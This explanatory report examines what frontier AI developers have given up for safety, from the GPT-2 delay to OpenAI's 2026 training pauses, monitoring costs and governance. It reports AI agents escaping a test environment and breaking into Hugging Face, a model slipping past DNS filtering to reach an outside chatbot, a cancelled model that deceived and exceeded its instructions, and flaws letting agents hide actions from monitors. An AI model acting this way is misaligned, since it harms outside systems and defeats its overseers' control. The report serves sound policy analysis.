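*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

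### Three early delays

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the full one, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

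The danger now looks exaggerated. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published a model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. The last stage of the delay probably achieved little, since readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized version already public. The delay was a bigger loss for researchers who wanted to study the model than for OpenAI, which had no product to sell and so gave up little revenue.

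GPT-4 is harder to judge. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. By its own account, OpenAI spent six of those months making the model safer and more reliable, and brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers. Much of that work would have been necessary anyway. Leike estimated around that time that making a pretrained model fit to release took about three months, so OpenAI might have been able to release GPT-4 roughly four months sooner. Customers also benefited from the wait, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers in its internal tests.

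Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI's own release. The chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. OpenAI's period of extra care applied only to its own product, so some of the public used the model before that period ended.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it did not want to speed up the development of more capable AI, so it chose to use the model for safety research first and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the public state of the art was smaller. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March, on the same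 day as GPT-4.

In hindsight, this was probably the most expensive of the three delays. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT existed, but by holding it back let ChatGPT become the household name. The public benefit is less certain. Anthropic may have postponed the rush to build chatbots by a few months, but it could not prevent the rush because another company was free to start it. The evidence of Anthropic's motive is also imperfect, because the company gave its explanation while launching a product, when it already knew how well ChatGPT had done. Anthropic was also small in 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of people.

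### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026, and explained why. It said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had released it for general sale, attackers could have used it to find the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

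Anthropic therefore offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Everyone else had access only to weaker models, such as Opus 4.7.

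Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Customers such as programmers and translators waited 63 days for a model of its class, until the company released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 had classifiers that rerouted most security and biology work, so security researchers outside the approved organisations waited longer for the abilities that had caused the concern.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was presenting the shortage as caution. This is plausible because Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic charged five times as much per token for it as for Opus 4.7. In June, the company was still rationing subscribers' use of Fable 5. To the extent that Anthropic could not have served everyone in April, it gave up nothing by restricting access.

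A chip shortage doesn't explain the rest of what Anthropic did. A company with too few chips could have raised the price, set up a waiting list or served its largest customers first. Anthropic instead chose organisations for their role in software security and offered them free use, which took up computing capacity it was supposedly short of. UK AISI's simulated network attack also supported Anthropic's account of the danger.

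Most likely, safety determined who got the model, and limited capacity made it easier for Anthropic to keep the group small. The company could settle how much each mattered by publishing its April estimate of how much demand it could serve and the date when more capacity arrived. For example, if it had enough chips for a general launch by early May, safety would account for at least the last month of the wait.

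### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

OpenAI's most serious safety failure of 2026 happened before release. In July, the company disclosed that several of its AI agents had gone looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, the agents used a previously unknown bug to escape the test environment. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved compromised accounts on four services.

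OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon let them execute code again under tighter restrictions, then checked each research workload before letting it continue.

A second problem arose with Astra, a model not involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards during Astra's development as well as at its release. Until then, OpenAI had not had to give up anything to keep this conditional promise.

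OpenAI set out what it had done on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.
- It was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the model would behave as intended.
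- It had not yet restarted a significant number of Astra workloads, because they did not meet the new security standard. Safety and alignment research would move to the new environments first.

Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The effects outlasted the two weeks. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety and alignment research, as saying "We are very far from everything running back to normal".

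OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. It also didn't say when the two-week pause took place or when it had expected to start the largest run. Because that run had not begun, outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI would have had to wait for chips or data anyway. Astra reached customers on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced it was slowing the model's development. OpenAI had never given a release date, so outsiders can't calculate how late the release was.

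OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides caution about future models. Any company whose software had just broken into another company's systems would have good legal and commercial reasons to switch it off and repair the fault. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own account partly contradicts this, since the company imposed the first restrictions immediately after the incident and because of it. The decision about the largest run is better evidence of a sacrifice. Repairing the network would have been enough to prevent the same escape, but OpenAI also made the run wait for evidence about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

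Anthropic did not pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had already admitted finding evidence, after OpenAI's disclosure, that its own models had breached real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It is hard to tell whether OpenAI gave up more than it needed to or Anthropic gave up too little without knowing how the two companies' safeguards compared at the time.

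### What monitoring takes from a fixed budget

The new monitoring may be more expensive than the pause. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring of all RL and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

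The system works in stages, like the successor to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

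OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, and says that this varies a good deal between workloads. Inference is the running of a model to produce text or actions. A company with a fixed supply of chips must fit both the inference and the monitoring into the same budget:

inference that fits = budget ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83% of the budget

So it can run about 17% less inference than before, not 20% less. To do the same amount, it would need 20% more compute.

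The effect on a training run is smaller, because in RL only the generation of attempts is inference that needs monitoring:

training that fits = budget ÷ (1 + 0.2 × share of compute spent on monitored inference)

OpenAI has not published that share, so the table shows several possibilities.

| Share spent on monitored inference | Compute needed for the same training | Training lost on a fixed budget |
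|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110% | 9% |
| 70% | 114% | 12% |
| 90% | 118% | 15% |

With a share of 70%, a run that used to take 60 days would take about 68 on the same chips. A company that trained this way all year would lose the equivalent of about 45 days of training, three times as much as in the two-week pause. The loss would recur every year unless the company made the monitoring use less compute or bought more chips.

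Monitoring could realistically come to need less compute. Anthropic's second generation of weapons classifiers needed far less than its first, although watching an agent through a long task is harder than checking a conversation for prohibited chemistry. Commercial interest doesn't readily explain the monitoring, because customers don't see what happens inside a research cluster, though it does protect OpenAI from another embarrassing break-in. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a developer has quantified a continuing sacrifice, and the sacrifice is large enough to matter.

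### The second pause

The August measures failed on 20 September, when a research model inside OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The model was trying to answer a research question, and it reached the chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) recounts the events in OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. This was faster than OpenAI's target required, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

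OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. It was broader than the August pause, covering training, testing and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. It planned a fresh run with better alignment measures, which meant discarding at least some of the compute already used. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

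Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

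KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access during frontier model training, which was one of the conditions for restarting. A model that can't practise on the live web may be worse at using it, though OpenAI can train it on simulated or saved websites. OpenAI has not published a measurement of any loss in performance.

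It is still unclear whether the October restart included OpenAI's largest planned run, which had been on hold since August. OpenAI's 23 October announcement that it had resumed training its most advanced models referred to the end of the September pause. The hold on the largest run began no later than 18 August, but its end date is unknown. If that run began on 1 October with the others, the delay was 44 days, counting from 18 August.

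Outside reviewers have given some reason to doubt how much the monitoring could detect. BNN Bloomberg also reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

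### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: GPT-6.1 was more prone to deception than previous models, and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called this a potentially dangerous combination. An agent that exceeds its instructions does more harm if it also conceals what it did, because its user may not find out and undo it until much later.

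The first Astra had behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, so GPT-6.1 appears to have reversed a recent improvement. Failing such a test is also stronger evidence than passing it, because a model as hard to monitor as Astra might pass by hiding its deception well.

The size of the sacrifice is hard to judge because there is little public evidence of what customers missed. A new version normally improves on the last one at coding and other work, but OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's scores. It is also not obvious that the model would have been the better product. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, emphasised its failure to stay within the scope of its tasks, and few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misleads them about it. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in avoiding another incident, since its agents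 had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

On the other hand, OpenAI had already paid to train the model and had planned its launch. A company that cared only about sales could have released it with more warnings and tighter limits, as OpenAI had done with the first Astra. The model existed, OpenAI gave its reason at the time, and customers did not get it. These facts strongly support the claim of a sacrifice on three of the four questions, provided GPT-6.1 really was better at what users wanted. The remaining question, how well OpenAI knew what it was giving up, is less clear.

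OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between one day and about two months longer for a new model, and the first Astra remained on sale throughout. OpenAI lost one version of a model and some weeks of sales, but it continued the line and could reuse much of what it had learned.

The decision seems to have been OpenAI's alone. Jain explained it publicly, but the reports do not identify who made the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Everyone in that chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Jackson credited OpenAI for its choice but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The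 same people could have reached the opposite decision on the same test results, and outsiders might never have learned of those results.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, in stages because the US government asked it to. Some customers again had to wait for a model that already existed, but this is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would give up voluntarily than the later cancellation of GPT-6.1. A company that depends on the government for contracts and permits has reasons to agree to such a request whether or not it shares the concern. Unlike the cancellation, however, the staged release had the advantage of giving somebody outside the company a say.

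## What kept sacrifices in place inside a company

Most restrictions last only if a company keeps choosing them, even after customers complain and the people who introduced them have left. An exception is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had to make only once. The table below lists 16 sacrifices and what has become of each. It leaves out promises that no company has yet had to keep, research that never became a product, and cases where it is unclear whether performance fell, such as Astra's limited looping and the cyber training of Opus 4.7.

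One of the 16 appears here for the first time. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open gpt-oss models to run more safety tests, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the models the following month.

| What the developer gave up | Measured cost | Stated reason | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
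| Naming people in photographs (OpenAI) | Over 98% of such requests refused | Privacy, the law and bias | Kept |
| Penalising bad-looking reasoning in training (OpenAI) | An early gain in performance, seen in a less advanced model | Keeping misbehaviour visible | Kept, with accidental lapses |
| Data on viruses that infect eukaryotes (Arc Institute) | Near-random predictions for proteins from human viruses | Biosecurity | Kept |
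| Compute for weapons classifiers (Anthropic) | 23.7% more compute at first, about 1% in the 2026 design | Preventing help with weapons | Kept, with a cheaper version developed |
| Compute for monitoring its own models (OpenAI) | About 20% of the inference monitored | Catching unauthorised actions | Kept |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Up to about two months' wait for GPT-6.2 | Deception and exceeding instructions | Kept |
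| Showing users the raw reasoning (OpenAI) | Never measured | Monitoring, user experience and competition | Narrowed: fuller summaries |
| Voice cloning (OpenAI) | Never measured | Impersonation | Narrowed: approved customers only |
| Fable's answers on hacking and biology (Anthropic) | Under 5% of sessions at launch; 5.1 points on a coding test for Fable 5.1 | Misuse | Narrowed several times |
| General sale of Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 63 days until Fable 5 | A head start for defenders | Replaced by classifiers |
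| Financial sites in Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Never measured | Prompt injection | Replaced by a request for permission |
| Memory in ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Never measured | Prompt injection | Reversed in later agents |
| Immediate release of GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 264 days | Misuse | Delay over |
| Release of the first Claude in 2022 (Anthropic) | Less than a year | Not speeding up AI development | Delay over |
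| Earlier release of gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A few weeks | More safety tests | Delay over |
| RL training in August 2026 (OpenAI) | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Securing its research systems | Pause over; largest run unclear |

"Kept" means only that there is no public sign of a change. The four delays at the bottom were always going to end, so they aren't evidence of what makes a restriction last. Of the other 12 cases, developers kept six and loosened or dropped six.

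Companies have had little chance or reason to reverse three of the six sacrifices that survived. Arc can't change the copies of Evo 2 that people have already downloaded, OpenAI has no reason to revive GPT-6.1 now that it sells GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's expanded monitoring is about four months old. The other three are restrictions that the companies have been free to drop for more than a year: OpenAI's refusal to name people, its policy on chains of thought, and Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

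### How much is lost, and by whom

A restriction is easier to accept when the loss is small, but a small loss isn't enough to keep it in place. OpenAI left memory out of ChatGPT agent in 2025 with little loss to users, but still gave memory to the agents that followed. The loss had probably grown by then, because an always-on assistant that forgot its user every day would be a poor product, even though an agent that books one dinner can manage without memory.

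Better technology can help a company keep a restriction or lift it. Anthropic made its weapons classifiers much cheaper to run, which removed much of the reason to drop them. Better safeguards also allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5 rather than withhold the whole model, and the company let Claude open financial sites after measured attack rates fell. Replacing a restriction may therefore leave people as well protected as before. To check, outsiders would need results from the same tests for the old and new arrangements, and the companies have mostly not published these.

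All three restrictions that have lasted more than a year affect few users directly; most people never ask how to purify a restricted chemical, for example. But Fable's safeguards also affected a small share of sessions, and Anthropic loosened them repeatedly. The difference may be who the affected users were. Biologists and security engineers work for organisations that Anthropic wanted as customers, and security workers complained publicly soon after the launch. Blind users also complained about OpenAI's limits on faces, but OpenAI offered to work on better descriptions and still refused to name anyone.

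### Benefits the company wants anyway

The clearest pattern in the table is that restrictions tend to last when they also benefit the company in some other way. Refusing to name people helps OpenAI avoid privacy lawsuits. Hiding its models' raw reasoning makes them harder to copy, and OpenAI has done so for two years even though rivals displayed theirs. Its policy on chains of thought also helps its engineers, who have used them to find faulty training tasks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in adding memory, however, and that restriction lasted about a year.

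The restrictions most likely to last are therefore often the weakest evidence of what a company would give up for safety alone. Evo 2 is an exception, but its developer, Arc, is a nonprofit and had no paying customers to lose. Someone inside a company who wants a restriction to last could improve its chances by finding another department that benefits from it, such as legal.

### Incidents and written thresholds

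After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI accepted several losses within weeks. It paused work, extended its monitoring and, as Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September, deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. OpenAI has never publicly named the model, so outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

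OpenAI faced other pressures besides the incident. Just over a week before it announced that it was slowing down, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not, according to TechSpot. OpenAI also risked losing more staff. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and at least three other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that even more researchers would leave without a pause.

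An incident is probably more likely to start a sacrifice than to keep it in place. OpenAI's first pause in RL lasted two weeks, but the monitoring became a standing requirement. A second escape followed in September, so nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would keep the monitoring through a year without incidents.

A threshold written in advance gives a company less room to argue once it has a valuable model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dated from 2023, and the company slowed Astra under it without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. But OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Just before releasing Astra, it wrote that, according to its retrospective tests, even its July production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

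A company can also rewrite its thresholds. OpenAI said it was revising the framework 11 days after invoking it, and Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause six months earlier. A revision may well improve the rules, since OpenAI's were mostly written when the dangers were theoretical. Still, a written threshold binds a company more firmly if changing it takes longer than developing the next model.

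OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set it before seeing the results. Cancelling the model may have been a considerable loss. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement over the first Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Working independently may have been part of the problem, because according to Ray the model did not check back for directions.

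### The pledge of 20% for Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Keeping that promise would have been a sacrifice, because chips used for this research could not train or run products.

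*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the company never delivered that compute. The team received far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. In December 2023, the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage prevented more ambitious work.

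Nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. One source listed several ways to read the promise, which the table compares. The table's figures assume that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

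With one unit in the first year, OpenAI would have broken its promise under the first two readings and been on schedule under the third. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, after ten months, so it never reached a fourth year. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike publicly that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones.

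Almost none of the conditions that might have protected the pledge were present. The amount was large, and every team that wanted chips had a reason to resist it. The research concerned future systems, so it did little for the products OpenAI was selling. No recent accident had made the danger vivid. The pledge was in writing but had no schedule, and nobody outside the management that allocated the chips could enforce it.

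It did have a powerful sponsor in Sutskever until November 2023, when he voted to remove Altman and Altman returned. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Five sources said access got worse after November, but another said the problems had existed from the beginning. If that source is right, Sutskever's loss of influence hastened the failure but didn't cause it.

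Because the promise was fixed at 20% of OpenAI's 2023 compute, it should have become easier to keep as the company grew. If total compute had doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), the promised amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. But the team had to ask for its share in the early years, when chips were scarcest.

OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 uses a similar share of compute, equal to about 20% of the inference it covers. But OpenAI requires monitoring on certain types of work, so every run of that work includes it. A manager would have to break or change a rule to save the compute used for monitoring, whereas managers only had to reject a request to withhold compute from Superalignment.

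### Who has the power to accept a loss

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so it can't stop a model by itself. According to Entrepreneur, under the 2023 design the group worked from a preparedness team's monthly reports, and the board could overrule the company's leaders on release decisions.

The safety committee of OpenAI's board has gained authority over time. OpenAI (2024) created it the same month it disbanded Superalignment. The committee began with four members, including Altman, and made recommendations to the full board. Later that year, Altman left the committee, and OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

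The committee became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter gained the right to attend all of the for-profit company's board meetings, though not as a member. He said the committee could "request delays", which sounds weaker than OpenAI's own description of its power. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

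There appears to be no public record of either body stopping a model. GPT-6.1 is the most likely case, but Ray does not mention a committee. The committee may still have played a part. Managers may also drop a model because they expect a veto, which outsiders cannot distinguish from a committee that never objects. OpenAI could show the difference without revealing confidential discussions by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed, delayed or changed each year.

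A procedure can provide some of the same protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra had to go through before staff could use it. Because a blocking check keeps a model out of use until it passes, nobody needs the standing to halt use that has already begun. This should make caution depend less on one influential person than it did for Superalignment. OpenAI doesn't explain who can waive the check.

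Anthropic's best-known safeguard works through its board. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic thought this was insufficient because it leaves directors accountable only to stockholders. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in that choice. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Directors chosen by the Trust have made up a majority of the board since April 2026, according to a review of the Trust's influence by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor.

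This gives the Trust influence over who runs Anthropic but no direct say over releases. Anthropic does not appear to have credited the Trust with any decision in the table. For example, Dianne Penn, a head of product management, explained the limits on Fable 5 by telling Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

Investors and founders also hold power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, in The Next Web, then described plans to give the founders extra votes because chief executive Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. Anthropic's October filing, which Fortune covered in an article on the company's dual-class shares, lets the Trust elect most of the board and gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything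 else. Public shareholders would therefore struggle to make Anthropic drop an expensive safeguard, and equally to stop the founders from dropping one.

### The argument that safety pays

Some people doubt that companies make real sacrifices for safety, arguing that safe systems sell better. If businesses will pay more for software that doesn't delete their files or leak their customers' data, a developer that gives up some raw ability to prevent those failures is investing in a better product. InstructGPT supports this argument, since users preferred it to the more capable GPT-3. Astra also supports it in one respect, because OpenAI reports that it handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

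InterCapital, an investment firm, applies the argument to Anthropic. It says the company's legal form, its Trust and its steady publication of safety research have helped it win customers in regulated industries. But it also calls coding a main selling point and estimates Claude's share of business coding work at 42 to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Customers who came for the coding would have come without the safety measures, so these figures don't show that safety attracted them.

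The argument works only while buyers can see the benefit. Suppose a safeguard drives away 3% of customers and would attract 5% more if everybody could recognise its value. If only a share *s* of those potential customers can recognise it:

net change in customers = 5% × *s* − 3%

The company has a net gain only if *s* is above 60%. Customers can notice when an agent deletes their email, but they can't easily tell that a chain of thought has become less informative or that a company has stopped monitoring its research cluster. A reputation for safety may not protect these safeguards either, because it belongs to the company as a whole, and the company could drop a safeguard that buyers can't see and keep its reputation.

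Buyers may also recognize a benefit but not want to pay for it because it goes to someone else. A filter on virus data protects people who might catch a disease, but few of them buy biology models. A virologist who uses a filtered model gets a worse tool and no more protection than anyone else.

Employees can see some things that customers can't, which may be why the fear of resignations matters. Employees don't always prevail, though. Researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team knew they hadn't received their compute, and several left, but the company still didn't deliver it.

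### What the public record leaves out

Fifteen of the 16 cases come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which also supplied most of the stated reasons and measurements. The conditions also overlap. Anthropic's weapons classifiers became cheaper to run, affected few customers and followed from a written policy, so it is impossible to tell which of these mattered most. Only 12 of the cases are restrictions that could have lasted, too few to cover the 64 possible combinations of six conditions that can each be present or absent.

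Some sacrifices are never made public. An engineer who rejects a faster design because it would be hard to monitor, or a manager who cancels a dangerous experiment, has no reason to announce it. There are therefore probably more sacrifices than the public record shows, and the unreported ones may be more sincere, since nobody got credit for them.

Unannounced reversals bias the record in the opposite direction. Companies like to announce that a safeguard has become less annoying, which is why the loosening of Fable's restrictions is well documented. They have less reason to say publicly that they have stopped doing something customers never saw. Anyone can check that ChatGPT still refuses to name a stranger, but outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word on the status of its training policy and internal monitoring. If companies had secretly dropped three restrictions beyond the 12 counted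 here, the share kept would fall from 6 in 12 to 6 in 15, or 40%.

Outsiders often learn of such reversals from former staff, who may have reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements said the company could take back former employees' vested equity if they criticised it, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report* (2025) covers an outside attempt to piece the record together from legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts. These methods are most likely to uncover broken promises at companies with many reporters watching and many unhappy former employees, so a developer with a cleaner record may only have attracted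 less attention.

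## Competition and rules that bind rivals too

A company with strong internal rules can still stop accepting worse performance for safety if its competitors don't accept it too. It may lose customers to less restricted products, and another company's model may cause the harm it hoped to prevent. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can safely slow down on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Whether they are right depends largely on how much a developer loses by being careful alone.

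### When restraint pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models, and each must decide whether to adopt a safeguard that makes its model less useful. The figures below are invented and show profit in billions of dollars.

- If both make the same choice, each earns 50 from sales.
- If only one adopts the safeguard, it loses some sales to the other. The table shows what happens if it loses 4 and if it loses 20.
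- A developer without the safeguard expects to lose 10 through its own accidents, for example in lawsuits. Those accidents also reduce the other developer's profit by 10, because they damage trust in AI products generally.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's profit if a lone adopter loses 4 in sales | A's profit if a lone adopter loses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Safeguard | 50 | 50 |
| Safeguard | No safeguard | 36 | 20 |
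| No safeguard | Safeguard | 44 | 60 |
| No safeguard | No safeguard | 30 | 30 |

When a lone adopter loses only 4 in sales, A does better with the safeguard whatever B does, because it avoids 10 in accidents. A therefore has reason to keep the safeguard without any agreement or law. When a lone adopter loses 20, A does better without the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the safeguard and earn 30, although they would have earned 50 if both had kept it.

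A simple promise doesn't solve the problem, because each developer can earn 60 instead of 50 by secretly breaking it. Verification can. Suppose each keeps the safeguard only as long as the other does, and B has a probability *p* of discovering a breach early enough to respond before it loses sales. A's expected profit from cheating is then:

60 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p* = 60 − 30*p*

This is less than 50 when *p* is above one third, so the checking doesn't have to be perfect. If A must also pay a fine, *F*, whenever somebody detects a breach, the probability of detection can be lower:

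*p* > 10 ÷ (30 + *F*)

With a fine of 70, a 10% chance of detection is enough. A law could also make restraint worthwhile without any agreement. If courts made developers pay for more of the harm they cause, so that A expected its own accidents to cost it more than 20, A would adopt the safeguard even if B did not.

The example leaves out harm that falls on the public rather than on either company. It also has only two developers, and a third that stayed outside the agreement could take customers from both. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made this argument about China when he told an interviewer that "We can't pause", because the Chinese would not (quoted by Curi and colleagues). The argument is stronger against a long halt than against a safeguard that reduces performance by a few points, since a company with a lead can absorb that loss and stay ahead.

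Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more general version of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they first circulated in 2013. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to put into its AI, and more safety slows the team down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. They found that extra teams and greater hostility between teams can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

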